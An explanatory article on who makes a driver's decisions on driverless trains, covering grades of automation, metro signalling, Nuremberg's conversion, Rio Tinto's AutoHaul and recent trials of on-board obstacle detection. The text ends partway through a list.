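# Who controls a driverless train: on-board intelligence, remote control rooms and staff on board

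## What a train driver decides, and how those decisions can be moved

A driverless train runs with no driver in the cab. Many metros and airport shuttles work this way, and so does an iron-ore railway in Western Australia. Nearly all run on closed lines, where fences, tunnels, viaducts or platform doors keep out people and road traffic. Railways and manufacturers now want to extend automatic running to open lines, the ordinary railways with level crossings, accessible track and many kinds of train.

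When a train has no driver in the normal sense, another person or a machine decides whether it may move, how fast it goes and when it stops. This can be a computer on the train or in a control room, a person at a desk in another city, or a member of staff in the carriage. Most railways combine these, and arguments about driverless trains are largely about which combination to use.

### The driver's job

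It helps to begin with a train that has a driver. For Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, a researcher rode with the crews of passenger trains on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden, wrote down what they did and asked the drivers to check the account. Their long inventory comes down to six tasks:

- Obey the movement authority, which is permission to run to a stated point. It comes from a lineside signal or by radio.
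- Control the speed. The Swedish drivers accelerate to an upper limit, coast down to a lower one and accelerate again, which saves energy. When crushed leaves make the rails slippery they brake earlier.
- Watch the track for people, animals, debris and road vehicles on level crossings, and check the position of the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another.
- Manage doors and departure: release the doors on the platform side, look along the platform, close the doors and confirm that they have locked.
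- Diagnose faults, from the cab displays and also from the feel of the train, since a strong jolt may mean a cracked rail. In winter the driver may have to climb down and clear snow and ice from the points.
- Look after people when something goes wrong, by radio, by announcement and together with any attendant, a member of staff on the train who does not normally drive it.

Drivers share some of these decisions with signallers and guards. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) reports interviews with eight people from the British railway, most of them current or former drivers. A signaller chooses the train's route and tells the driver how to respond to hazards beyond the driver's view. On trains that have a guard, the guard deals with fires and passenger trouble and can order a stop. The drivers' handbook lets the driver overrule either of them with good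 enough reason. The interviewees' accounts differed most on how much control drivers hand to the signaller. The interviewees came through ASLEF, the drivers' union, so their caution about automation is weak evidence of what the wider industry thinks, but their account of who does what is useful.

Under the Swedish procedure for obstacles, the driver and the traffic controller share the response. A driver who sees a dangerous object on the line brakes at once and reports its position. The traffic controller, who has a view of the whole line, then stops other trains, cuts the traction power if necessary and confirms when it is safe to proceed. Any replacement for the driver has to cover both the decision to stop and the decision to restart.

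Some of a driver's work is harder to write down. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) drew on three linked studies of Helsinki metro drivers before a planned automation of the metro. The drivers anticipated and interpreted events around the train, and they linked the other people who ran the system. A project that automates only the driving and the doors will lose those contributions unless it assigns them to someone else.

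### One train, from one station to the next

Machines already do or check much of this work. One example is a train waiting at a station on a line with the European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's standard train protection system.

The train first needs a route. Traffic supervision, meaning dispatchers or the control-room software that does their routine work, checks the trains against the timetable and requests the next stretch of track. The request goes to the interlocking, the safety logic that prevents two trains from receiving conflicting routes. *Connected or autonomous trains?* (Fantechi, 2019) stresses that the interlocking only grants one train exclusive use of the route or rejects the request. Finding another route when the track is busy is the job of traffic supervision.

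The movement authority is a train's permission to proceed, which applies "within the constraints of the infrastructure", according to the *Movement authority* entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). It extends as far as the clear track behind the train in front or the route that the interlocking has reserved, whichever is shorter. Under ETCS Level 1, beacons on the track pass data to the train at fixed points. Under Level 2, a trackside computer called the radio block centre sends the authority by radio. In a further version, which older documents call Level 3, the train must report its own position and confirm that no wagon has broken away, but the authority still comes from outside the train.

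Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces that permission. On-board equipment compares the train's speed and position with the speed limit and the end of the authority. It warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. According to Fantechi, the European target for functions whose failure could be catastrophic is no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation.

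A driver or automatic train operation (ATO) can then drive the train. ATO starts the train, regulates its speed and stops it at the platform. According to *Automatic Train Operation*, by the ERTMS Users Group, which contributes to the European specifications, ETCS supervises the movement for safety, while the on-board ATO equipment receives timetable data from the trackside and is meant to keep the train on time without wasting energy. An ATO error can make the train late or the ride rough, but ATP still enforces the limits on speed and distance. Railways could therefore automate power and braking long before any machine could watch the track in the driver's place.

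As the train moves on, the interlocking releases the track behind it for other trains. At the next station the train stops, the doors open and the sequence starts again. If no new authority arrives in time, for example because of a radio fault, the train stops and a person may have to get it moving again. ERA's *Authorisation for ERTMS train movement* entry allows for this. Besides a signal and a movement authority, it lists a formal instruction, which can let the train pass the point where its authority ended.

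All this equipment handles information about trains, routes and speeds. It does not normally detect fallen trees or trespassers, so on most railways the driver watches for them.

### The grades of automation

The grade of automation (GoA), a scale from 0 to 4, is the usual way to describe how much of a train driver's job machines have taken over. Driverless trains existed before the scale did. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 without drivers in cabs, about two decades before EN 62267, the European standard that would class it as GoA3. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, reprints the standard's allocation of tasks in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). In the condensed version below, "staff" means that people are responsible for the task, even if equipment helps them.

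| Task | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a safe route and keep trains apart | Staff (system may control points) | System | System | System | System |
| Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Avoid hitting obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
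| Control doors and check that it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Put the train into service and monitor its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |
| Operating staff the grade assumes on board | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | None |

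Simplified versions of the table often put "system" in the bottom-right cell, for emergencies at GoA4, as *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) does. The standard also allows control-centre staff to handle them, and the regulator's guidance depends on those staff. When obstacle detection stops a GoA4 train, an authorised person must record the suspected cause, how staff resolved it and that it is safe to continue. A person still decides whether to restart the train, as in Sweden, even though no staff are on board.

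In a paper from ERA (2022), Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center makes a broader criticism, arguing that the scale suggests a one-way transfer in which a few more tasks move to the machine at each grade until nobody is left. The paper's alternative is to give each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, and to build automation that detects when it has reached its limits and calls a person. On this view, routine driving is the first 70 or 80 percent of the problem, a figure that is illustrative rather than measured. The rest consists of lost train protection, poor localisation, faults that are hard to diagnose, bad weather and sports fans forcing the doors. The table is least helpful for these harder cases.

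### What the grade does not tell you

A train counts as GoA4 if it needs no staff on board, regardless of where the decisions are made, so two GoA4 trains can have almost opposite designs.

A typical driverless metro uses communications-based train control (CBTC), a radio signalling system in which a trackside computer called a zone controller makes the safety-critical decisions for all the trains in its area. The ATO on each train adjusts speed and stops at platforms, but Fantechi judges the train's real autonomy to be "almost null". *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) comes to a similar conclusion about most driverless trains at the time, including airport shuttles. It describes them as running to fixed timetables, at fixed distances from each other and under close human supervision.

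Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, has specified a design for GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines that adds two components to the GoA2 design. The first is a perception system of cameras, other sensors and software that takes over the driver's watch on the track. The second is a module that reproduces what a driver would do in an incident. One pilot train carried prototypes on a line at Kopidlno in the Czech Republic, which showed that the parts can work together on a real railway but not that they are safe enough for daily service. European law has moved more slowly than the design work, and the regulation that the European Commission (2023) adopted contains full ATO specifications only for GoA2.

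In the table's row for obstacles, "system" can mean either a fence and platform doors that keep people off the track, or a camera and a computer that detect them once they are there. The first solution requires a lot of construction but almost no judgement on the train, while the second leaves the line as it is but needs much more capable software.

The grade also doesn't reliably show whether staff are on board. The Docklands trains run with staff aboard, although the regulator notes that the system could technically operate at GoA4. The Community of Metros' *COMET Preventing Human Failures in Train Operations and the OCC* describes research on attendants, or "train captains", who work in the passenger car on unattended lines. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) cites a Chinese proposal for a finer scale, which subdivides GoA3 and GoA4 into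 three categories according to the driving functions the system performs and the conditions in which it can perform them.

### Driverless, autonomous and remote

"Driverless" and "autonomous" therefore need separate meanings. A driverless train has nobody in the cab and usually takes its directions from signalling and control-room systems on a closed line. The standard uses "driverless" for GoA3, but people ordinarily use it for GoA4 too. An autonomous train uses its own sensors to detect its surroundings and decides on board how to respond. This fits the older use of "autonomous" in robotics. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) quotes the engineering body SAE's description of that use: systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently".

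An autonomous train in this sense may decide to brake for a cow, but like any other train it still has to wait for a movement authority, the permission to proceed. Moving that permission on board is the difficult part. Researchers have looked at doing so, but the train would need to know its own position with great certainty and communicate reliably with other trains, and in 2020 it was unclear how a regulator could approve such a system. Fantechi doubts that railways will move much of this authority on board, because a fast train needs a long stretch of free track ahead of it and only the infrastructure can guarantee one. Fantechi allows an important exception for when the radio link fails, since a train with no driver will then need to make some decisions itself to creep forward safely.

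Manufacturers and the trade press use the words more freely. Alstom's *Rail automation made easy* calls any GoA4 train "fully autonomous" and says that autonomous trains need sophisticated sensors. That requirement fits a main-line prototype much better than the airport shuttles the same article compares to an elevator. Alstom's *Autonomous mobility* treats "autonomous mobility" and "automatic train operation" as synonyms. In the trade press, Oncea's (2024) *I'll See Your Autonomous Vehicle And Raise You An Autonomous Train* applies "autonomous" both to fenced-in metros and to Rio Tinto's 240-wagon ore trains, which controllers monitor from Perth. A reader who sees the word in a press release should check what the train can perceive and what it is allowed to decide on its own.

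"Remote control" is just as ambiguous. Remote supervision means watching automated trains from a control room and stepping in when one sends a request for help or fails. Remote driving means working the traction and brakes directly from outside the cab, mainly by video. One remote operator may do both within a few minutes. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024), in *Automation in Railway*, describe a workplace where the operator is responsible for all the trains in an area. When a train stops because of a door fault or animals on the line, it sends the operator a request. The operator studies the pictures from its front cameras, drives it clear with a lever and returns it to automatic control. Here the operator is the fallback, the person or procedure that takes over when the automation cannot continue. If remote driving does not solve the problem on a GoA4 train, a technician has to travel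 to the train.

A supervisor has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, whereas someone driving by video can't feel the train's speed or acceleration. *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (2024) points out that the remote driver must also allow for latency, the delay between giving a command and the train acting on it.

There are four main places to put the driver's decisions. Computers at the trackside and in a control room can direct the train along a closed line. A computer on the train can detect the train's surroundings and decide how to respond. A remote operator can drive over a video link, either routinely or only when the automation cannot handle a situation. A trained person can also stay on board, in the cab or among the passengers, ready to take over.

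## Closed lines directed from a control room

On a closed line, the railway deals with obstacles before a train arrives, so nobody has to look out for them and the train does not need sensors to detect them. The rest of the driving depends on position, speed and the timetable, which computers handle well, so the train does not need a driver either.

Metros suit driverless operation better than other railways. *Driverless rail vehicles*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, points out that metro networks are simple, usually run identical trains and have tunnels that limit outside influences.

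Supporters of automation expect benefits beyond lower staff costs. Computers brake and accelerate more consistently than human drivers, so trains can follow each other more closely. An operator can also add a train without finding a driver for it. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by a metro operator, lists both advantages and adds energy savings of 15 to 20 percent. Other estimates range from "up to 15 percent" in Nuremberg to about 30 percent in general. All three figures trace back to one supplier, Siemens, so they are better treated as sales claims than as measurements.

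### How CBTC moves a train

Most driverless metros use CBTC, the radio signalling introduced above. Alstom's *Who drives the driverless train?* goes through most of the sequence for metros like Sydney's:

1. Control-room software reads the timetable and requests a route, and the interlocking sets it.
2. The train establishes its position from beacons at known places on the track, and reports that position by radio.
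3. The zone controller at the trackside collects these reports and calculates how far each train may go.
4. The on-board computer, which holds data on the line's bends and slopes, turns the limit into a speed curve: the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. ATO drives within the curve and ATP brakes if the train exceeds it.
5. At the station the train stops in line with the platform doors. The on-board system opens both sets of doors together and prevents departure until they have closed.

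The speed curve follows from the train's stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its rate of braking. Nießen and Morast (2021), in *Integration automatisierter Eisenbahnfahrzeuge in die derzeitige Betriebsführung*, calculate a distance of about 200 metres from 70 km/h, leaving out reaction time. At half that speed the distance falls to a quarter, about 50 metres. When the train in front moves off, the zone controller moves the limit forward and the whole curve shifts with it. This lets trains run closer together than under older signalling, which divides the line into fixed sections and makes a following train wait until the one ahead has cleared a complete section.

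The operator Hochbahn is installing 400 beacons, 250 radio access points and 160 kilometres of cable for 25 kilometres of the Hamburg U-Bahn, which include 21 stations. It wants to run a train every 100 seconds, compared with a shortest regular interval of two and a half minutes today.

A metro can use CBTC and still have drivers. Berlin is fitting it to two U-Bahn lines for semi-automated running at intervals of less than 100 seconds, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Berlin's U-Bahn begins semi-automated CBTC conversion*. Much of the extra capacity that manufacturers credit to driverless trains therefore comes from the signalling and automatic driving, and a city can gain that capacity while keeping its drivers.

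Alstom also describes a newer design in which the train commands the points itself, without going through the interlocking.

### What the control room decides

In normal service, the software makes all the minute-to-minute decisions. On Nuremberg's driverless lines, it controls movement, braking, points, signals and doors, according to heise's *Autonomous trains*. Control-room staff step in for medical emergencies and emergency stops. They can also unlock a single door when they can see that it is safe but the computer cannot confirm it. They use the intercom to tell passengers what is happening.

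Staff also step in when the software fails. During the first months in Nuremberg, the system sometimes failed to set a route, and controllers set it by hand until engineers found the cause.

Sealing the line makes such interventions rarer, but each one still needs someone with good information and the authority to act. A study by the operator RATP Dev similarly links public trust in these metros to how well staff handle degraded running, when part of the system has failed and trains can't follow the normal procedure.

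### Barriers and detectors

Tunnels and viaducts protect the track between stations fairly cheaply. The platform edge is harder to protect because passengers have to come within a step of the track. Platform screen doors close it off with a wall whose doors line up with the train's. According to RATP Dev, they also help keep trains running regularly on busy lines.

Nuremberg's driverless metro has no platform doors. *Unattended Automated Metro Nuremberg*, a paper by PB Consult, an engineering firm that worked on the project, therefore calls the detection of people on the platform tracks "a critical issue". The project had an intrusion detection system specially developed. Cameras and radar cover the platforms. If someone falls onto the track, detectors in the track bed make the train brake. Other sensors raise an alarm when a person enters a tunnel. The train's own doors detect trapped people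 and objects and keep it from leaving. Staff in the control centre also watch the platforms.

A detector protects people less well than a platform door, which prevents the fall. It can only start the brakes afterwards, and a train that needs 200 metres to stop cannot stop in time for someone who falls 50 metres ahead of it. Detection is still much easier for these sensors than for a camera on a moving train, because they cover one short stretch of track from a fixed position, in lighting the railway controls, and can report a person there before the next train is close.

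### Sixty cities

Automated metros date from 1981, when the Port Liner opened in Kobe, Japan. The latest figures from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), are for the end of 2023, when 60 of the 202 cities with a metro had at least one GoA4 line, up from 13 cities in 2000. These lines measured 2,279 kilometres, or 11 percent of the world's metro length. Two-thirds of the GoA4 length was in the Asia-Pacific region and 15 percent in Europe.

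Growth has been fast, though slower than the industry forecast. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 kilometres of automated metro line in 42 cities at the end of 2018 and projected that the length would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan, but it only somewhat more than doubled.

Estimates of the total length also vary. A study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger put the 2023 figure at only 1,686 kilometres, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. Riyadh has since opened a 176-kilometre driverless network, which Gulf News' *List* (2025) ranks as the longest in the world. Adding Riyadh alone to UITP's larger figure gives about 2,450 kilometres.

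Four decades of growth show that cities trust these systems enough to keep buying them, but growth does not measure accidents per journey. Alstom goes too far when it says that its verified computers ensure "there are no accidents". In the summer of 2026, two empty driverless trains collided while shunting in Nuremberg, according to the German news report *Bahn*.

### Nuremberg: converting a line while it runs

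Converting a metro line that already carries passengers to driverless operation is harder than building a driverless line from scratch. Nuremberg converted an existing line, and for a year and a half it ran trains with and without drivers on the same track.

The reason was the cost of construction. In the 1990s the city wanted a third line, the U3, and decided to save money by running it through the existing U2 tunnel in the centre. Trains on the shared section would have to run two minutes apart or less. Only automation could achieve that, according to KOINNO's *Prüfung und Beschaffung einer vollautomatischen U-Bahn* (2019), a case study published for the German economics ministry. With drivers, the city would have had to run fewer U2 trains to make room for the U3.

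The whole project cost €610 million, of which the operator, VAG, paid €140 million. VAG received only one valid bid, from Siemens. The bid did not meet the terms of the tender, so VAG cancelled the tender and negotiated with Siemens over 20 rounds. Railway Gazette put the resulting contract at €185 million for the control equipment and 30 trains. The equipment passes data between track and train through inductive loops, so Nuremberg reached GoA4 without the radio link of CBTC.

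Driverless U3 trains began regular service in June 2008. They alternated with U2 trains that still had drivers on 3.5 kilometres of shared track. Meanwhile, VAG and Siemens tested automatic running on the rest of the U2 between one and four in the morning, up to five nights a week, with staff on board to intervene. The first driverless U2 trains carried passengers on 28 September 2009. Railway Gazette reported that four of the line's eight trains were soon running automatically, and the others followed by early 2010.

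Müller (2009), VAG's managing director, reported on the U3's first half-year in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around*. The line made 67,750 trips with 99 percent availability. U2 trains with drivers caused some of its delays, and Müller concluded that two kinds of operation are much harder to handle than one. Service staff also contributed to the good result. They rode on every train in those months, and when doors failed to close, they could usually fix the problem before passengers noticed.

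With both lines automatic, trains can run every 100 seconds through the centre. Siemens' *Nuremberg* (2013) compares this with a typical 200 seconds for trains with drivers, or 36 trains an hour in each direction instead of 18. Berlin's plans suggest that better signalling would have closed much of that gap even with drivers. The clearer gain from having no driver is flexibility. When a big event fills the platforms, the system can send extra trains straight from the depot into gaps in the timetable.

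Later trains can run in either mode, which lets VAG keep fewer vehicles in reserve. The city is adding about two kilometres and two stations to the U3. Stadt Nürnberg's *Neuer Streckenabschnitt der U3* (2026) schedules roughly a year of tests by VAG before the new section opens in the first half of 2028.

### AutoHaul: 2,000 kilometres without a tunnel

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system runs driverless trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, on a railway that is too long to enclose as a metro line can be. Monash University's *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research* gives the network's size as 2,000 kilometres. According to Rio Tinto, an average return trip from port to mine covers about 800 kilometres and takes 40 hours, including loading and unloading. The trains are 2.4 kilometres long and pass over 42 public level crossings, as Rail Skills Hub's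 *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* notes. Sneider reported in *Progressive Railroading* that the railway carried more than 320 million tonnes of ore in 2022.

Staff in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, set the routes, and the trains then run under a system modelled on ETCS Level 2. Jackson's 2019 article in *Railway Gazette International*, based mainly on information from Rio Tinto's rail adviser Shaun Robertson, describes a driver preparing the train, setting up the data connection with the control centre, climbing down and turning on automatic train operation with a switch on the outside of the locomotive. Blue lights on the roof warn people nearby that the train is running automatically, and the control system sends it off when its turn comes.

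At level crossings, AutoHaul puts sensors beside the track, as Nuremberg does at its platforms. Busier crossings, which have lights and barriers, also have obstacle detection. Cameras switch on as a train approaches so that controllers can see the crossing. If the equipment detects a vehicle there, the system shortens the train's movement authority so that the train stops before the road, and issues a new one when the crossing is clear. This can prevent a collision with a truck that has broken down on the crossing, but not with a vehicle that pulls out when the train no longer has room to stop.

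Between crossings, the train can detect almost nothing ahead of it. Each locomotive has an impact detector and a video recorder, so the controller in Perth reviews the footage after the train has hit something and decides whether it may continue. Some of the supplier's publicity suggests otherwise. Hitachi Rail's *Driverless Trains* (2023) describes cameras and machine learning that determine how the train responds when it "sees" a kangaroo. Later that year, Hitachi Rail's *Australia* (2023) described the same kind of technology as still under study, with equipment from two possible vendors tested over some 10,000 kilometres of the network. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, also lists forward-looking cameras for AutoHaul as the subject of a feasibility study.

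Running a train that cannot detect obstacles ahead is acceptable here mainly because the line crosses desert. Few people live nearby, the trains carry no passengers, and hitting an animal does little damage to a train this heavy. Away from the crossings, track workers are most at risk. They are protected by an electronic system linked to the control system, with satellite positioning as a second check on where trains and staff are. The regulator reports that Rio Tinto is developing transponders that would make a train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reaches certain worksites.

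Other detectors beside the line have taken over some of the driver's diagnostic work. The train stops automatically if they find equipment dragging under a wagon, and is limited to 40 km/h until the next stopping point if they find an overheated axle bearing.

Rio Tinto never tried to automate everything. Drivers still work the trains at the ports and coastal yards, take them through the loading station at two mines and help push them up steep grades near three other mines. Some former drivers now work in response teams around the network. When a train stops on the main line, a team goes to it, looks for the fault, makes small repairs and either restarts the automatic system or drives the train away.

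By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trainsets were running without crews. On a section that takes about 25 minutes, travel times had typically varied by five minutes either way with drivers, but varied by 30 seconds with automatic trains. Robertson attributed the largest safety gain to drivers no longer having to travel long distances by road to change shifts. Rio Tinto says this saves almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year. These are the company's own results, but they are plausible. A railway with shorter shifts and staffed stations would gain less from the reduction in road travel.

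### Why not close the whole network?

A national railway is longer than a metro, and its surroundings are less empty than the Pilbara's. It has level crossings, open platforms, bridges and stretches of line behind back gardens. heise's article, which draws on interviews with Siemens, concludes that long-distance routes are too long and complex to monitor everywhere and that trying to do so would be very expensive. Fences would not keep everything off the track either, and Ireneus Suwalski of Siemens recalls a shopping trolley that someone threw onto the track from a bridge in Berlin.

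Keeping obstacles out would also solve only part of the problem. Nießen and Morast describe how German drivers and signallers work separately in normal service but have to cooperate when a signal or a set of points fails. For example, the signaller may dictate a written order, which the driver follows in place of the signal. About 95 percent of German lines use the operating procedure in which these exchanges occur. A driverless train would need some way to receive and carry out such orders, even on a perfectly fenced line. Platforms, control rooms and depots would need changes too, and Hitachi Rail, which sells such systems, concedes that the cost of rebuilding a large network "might prove decisive".

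Supporters of closed lines can answer that a railway need automate only the parts of its network that it can protect, leaving drivers on the rest. According to heise, the industry is already moving this way, with GoA4 on suitable urban lines, step-by-step automation of the yards where trains park, and GoA2 assisting drivers on long-distance routes. AutoHaul has a similar boundary between the main line and the port. RATP Dev, which has a commercial interest in recommending automation widely, advises it "only where it addresses a genuine operational or capacity need".

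The answer is convincing for a line whose trains never leave it, such as a metro or a mining railway, but weaker for trains that also run on open line. An intercity train that covers 50 kilometres of protected track and 300 kilometres of open line would need a driver for the 300, and the railway would save little by letting that driver sit idle for the other 50. Rio Tinto can put a driver aboard at the edge of the port because an ore train has to stop there anyway. A passenger express would have to make an extra stop to pick up the driver or carry the driver all the way.

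## Trains that perceive and decide for themselves

An open line would need far too many trackside detectors like those in Nuremberg and the Pilbara. Sensors on a train cover whatever track it runs on, so an old branch line needs little new equipment.

A computer on the train can also start braking within about a second of an object coming into view, even in a valley without mobile coverage. A remote operator has to receive the picture, recognise the danger and send a command back, which is impossible if the radio link has failed.

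Railways also have a more immediate reason, a shortage of drivers, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), an article from Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme. Moving empty trains between sidings and stations takes up qualified drivers' time, and the low speeds make this work an attractive place to start automating.

On-board equipment can take over two kinds of decision, either together or separately. The first is the signalling decisions about which points to set and how closely to follow the train in front. The second is the driver's judgement of whether the track ahead is clear.

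### Signalling decisions on board

In Alstom's newer metro design, trains command the points themselves. The on-board computer has the train's destination and can work out from it which points the train will need. Chinese metro suppliers use a similar principle in what they call train autonomous control systems. This approach is attractive because it shortens the chain of messages and requires less trackside equipment.

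Equipment at the points must still ensure that only one train can reserve them at a time. This kind of signalling also does not detect a person on the track, so the metro still needs its barriers.

Main-line researchers are working on related ideas in R2DATO, an automation project with 77 partners and a budget of €160.8 million, according to Europe's Rail. One idea is virtual coupling, in which two trains run close together as if they were one, with no mechanical connection. Ordinary signalling keeps the second train far enough back to stop even if the first were already stationary. Virtual coupling allows a shorter gap because the first train also needs some distance to stop. If both brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap only has to cover the second train's reaction time and any error in measuring the distance. At 80 km/h, a train travels 22 metres during a one-second reaction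 time.

The second train therefore needs a fast and accurate measurement of the gap. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and NS, the main Dutch passenger operator, tested a way to provide one over three days in April 2025, in a yard at Amersfoort. Unterhuber, Schmidhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Train-to-Train Short Range Communication and Relative Localization based on IEEE802.15.4*, describe radio units in boxes on the trains' couplers. The units exchange time-stamped messages and calculate the distance from the time the signals take:

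*d* = *c* (*R*₁*R*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + *P*₁ + *P*₂)

Here *c* is the speed of light, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the round-trip times that the two units measure, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the times they take to process a message before replying. Each round-trip time includes two journeys through the air and the other unit's processing time. The formula removes the processing times and leaves the time for a single journey. Measuring from both ends also compensates for clocks that run at slightly different rates, which matters because light covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

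The team made about 100 runs, totalling some 30 kilometres. The radio's distance error grew from about 20 centimetres at 3 metres to 80 centimetres at 250 metres. These figures are rough, because the laser tracker that supplied the reference distances had outages and was at times about as inaccurate as the radio. On the data link, directional antennas never lost two messages in a row, while antennas that received from all sides lost up to 20 in a row at the longest distances. Those losses occurred because parked trains, masts and a fence reflected the signal.

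People drove the trains throughout. According to DLR's *Train research* (2025), the trains ran one behind the other at gaps of 15 to 80 metres and speeds of 10 to 25 km/h, while a screen showed the drivers the measured distance. The project's official report, *Test planning execution and analysis of Short Range Communications (SRC)* by Unterhuber and Mullankuzhy (2026), concludes that the system performs well enough for safety-critical functions. But the report's introduction requires virtually coupled trains to hold their gap to within centimetres, and the measured errors were at least 20 centimetres. The report leaves the stability of automatic control and the safety of the whole system to later research. The Amersfoort trials tested a measuring instrument that a self-controlling pair of trains would need, but no such pair has run there yet.

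### From camera to brake

Perception raises different problems, because the computer has to interpret a scene that nobody arranged for it. The NS trial between Hengelo and Enschede, near the German border, offers a good example of how one decision passes through such a system. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, the R2DATO report also known as D38.4, describe tests in which staff placed a mannequin on a track in the Enschede yard and the train approached it at 20 km/h. The sequence is as follows:

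1. The train works out where it is. On start-up, the software compares the train's coordinates with the beacons on a digital map, selects the last beacon the train would have passed and calculates the distance from it. Automatic driving cannot begin without this position.
2. A stereo camera takes ten pairs of pictures a second. A nearby object shifts further between the left and right pictures than a distant one, which gives its distance.
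3. A neural network searches the pictures for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. Tracking software compares successive pictures to filter out momentary errors. Another network traces the rails as far as the first set of points, to establish whether the object is on the train's own track.
4. A central module, which also manages the train's list of tasks, assigns the object to a zone. The train must stop for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and slow down for anything up to 1.5 metres away. As a precaution, the module treats the object as closer than the camera measured.
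5. An adapter compares the object's position with the next red signal and gives the nearer of the two to the ATO as the limit. The ATO then brakes as it would for a signal.
6. If the object is within 15 metres, or the perception system reports a fault, the central module bypasses the ATO. It has the adapter request full service braking directly from the train's control computer.

Together, the computers in this chain take just over 0.4 seconds. The engineers allowed one second, to include the camera, the network and the brakes. Adding this reaction time, *t*, to the braking formula given earlier makes the stopping distance *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 km/h, with a braking rate of 1.1 metres per second squared, the train travels 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres afterwards, about 20 metres in total. At 80 km/h, the stopping distance is 247 metres.

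The train also carried a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a thermal camera. The engineers used only the stereo camera while the train was moving, because they had doubts about the lidar's reliability and wanted to concentrate on the operation as a whole.

ATP still enforced the signals and speed limits. It has no information about obstacles, so it cannot correct a perception system that misses one. The chain reacts safely to faults it can recognise, such as a missing picture or a lost position, but if the network fails to recognise a person, there is no fault message and the train keeps going.

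The German AutomatedTrain project deals with this risk by giving its software a simpler task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland explains that the project uses no AI or machine learning for safety functions, because of current standards. The system compares sensor data with a digital map to avoid mistaking a fixed part of the railway for an obstacle. It treats everything else on the track alike, without trying to classify it. Depending on the zone, the train sounds its horn, brakes normally or applies the emergency brake. The emergency command bypasses ETCS and goes to the vehicle's control system, which shortens the reaction time and simplifies approval.

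The NS train can couple automatically because it identifies the object ahead as a train that it is meant to approach. A system that treats all objects alike cannot make that distinction, but it is easier to justify to an assessor. The German project also assumes that ETCS keeps trains apart, so its sensors do not have to prevent collisions between them. This is reasonable if the yard has ETCS, but no Dutch yard does, so NS could not make the same assumption.

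The designs also differ over restarting. When an object leaves the track, the NS system keeps the restriction for a short time as a precaution, then lifts it automatically. The German train waits for the control centre because, according to the project, a person can currently assess the situation more reliably and get the train moving sooner than the technical system can.

### Four demonstrations

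Four recent projects have put such systems on full-sized trains. Only one, EDITA, has carried passengers, with a driver on board to take over if needed.

| Train | Where it ran | Source of movement authority | What it did automatically | Safety staff on board | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS Sprinter, 2025 | Hengelo–Enschede, Netherlands, 8 km | Lineside signals | Driving, obstacle response, coupling, changing cabs, shutdown | Safety driver and test ride supervisor | No |
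| ARTE diesel train, 2024 | Northeim–Bodenfelde, Germany, 36 km | Lineside signals | Driving, reading signals, changing cabs, reversing | Safety driver and test manager | Test runs only |
| EDITA, 2025 | Kopidlno–Dolní Bousov, Czech Republic, 24 km | ETCS Level 2 | Driving and obstacle response | Driver | Yes |
| AutomatedTrain Mireo, 2026 | Test sites at Wildenrath and Berlin-Spandau, Germany | ETCS Level 2 | Preparation, driving, obstacle response, parking | Safety driver | No |

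The first three ran on working lines. The Mireo ran in a protected environment, although some publicity describes it as an open-line demonstration.

### Hengelo to Enschede: 49 runs

The Dutch trial has the most detailed published results. It used a Sprinter New Generation, an electric passenger train that its manufacturer, CAF, had adapted for the trial. The line has two tracks, one intermediate station and three level crossings, and carries regional, intercity, international and freight trains. Regular traffic had priority, so the test timetable changed from day to day.

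Between June and September 2025, the train completed 49 runs at GoA4. They covered about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes, an average of 40 km/h. On a typical run, the train left a siding at Hengelo, stopped briefly at Enschede Kennispark and continued to Enschede station, where it changed direction. The train carried a safety driver and a test ride supervisor, either of whom could stop the run, as well as a test leader and CAF's engineers.

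The first week went badly. Several new subsystems were working together for the first time, and the team struggled to identify which one had caused a problem. Maintenance work was also changing the track layout, which made the digital map out of date. By the start of the second and final week, the software was fairly stable, and the train later ran at GoA4 on the route for a full day.

The safety driver took over for several reasons:

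- The timetable data for other trains was wrong, and the test train would have run at the wrong time.
- The train lost track of its position.
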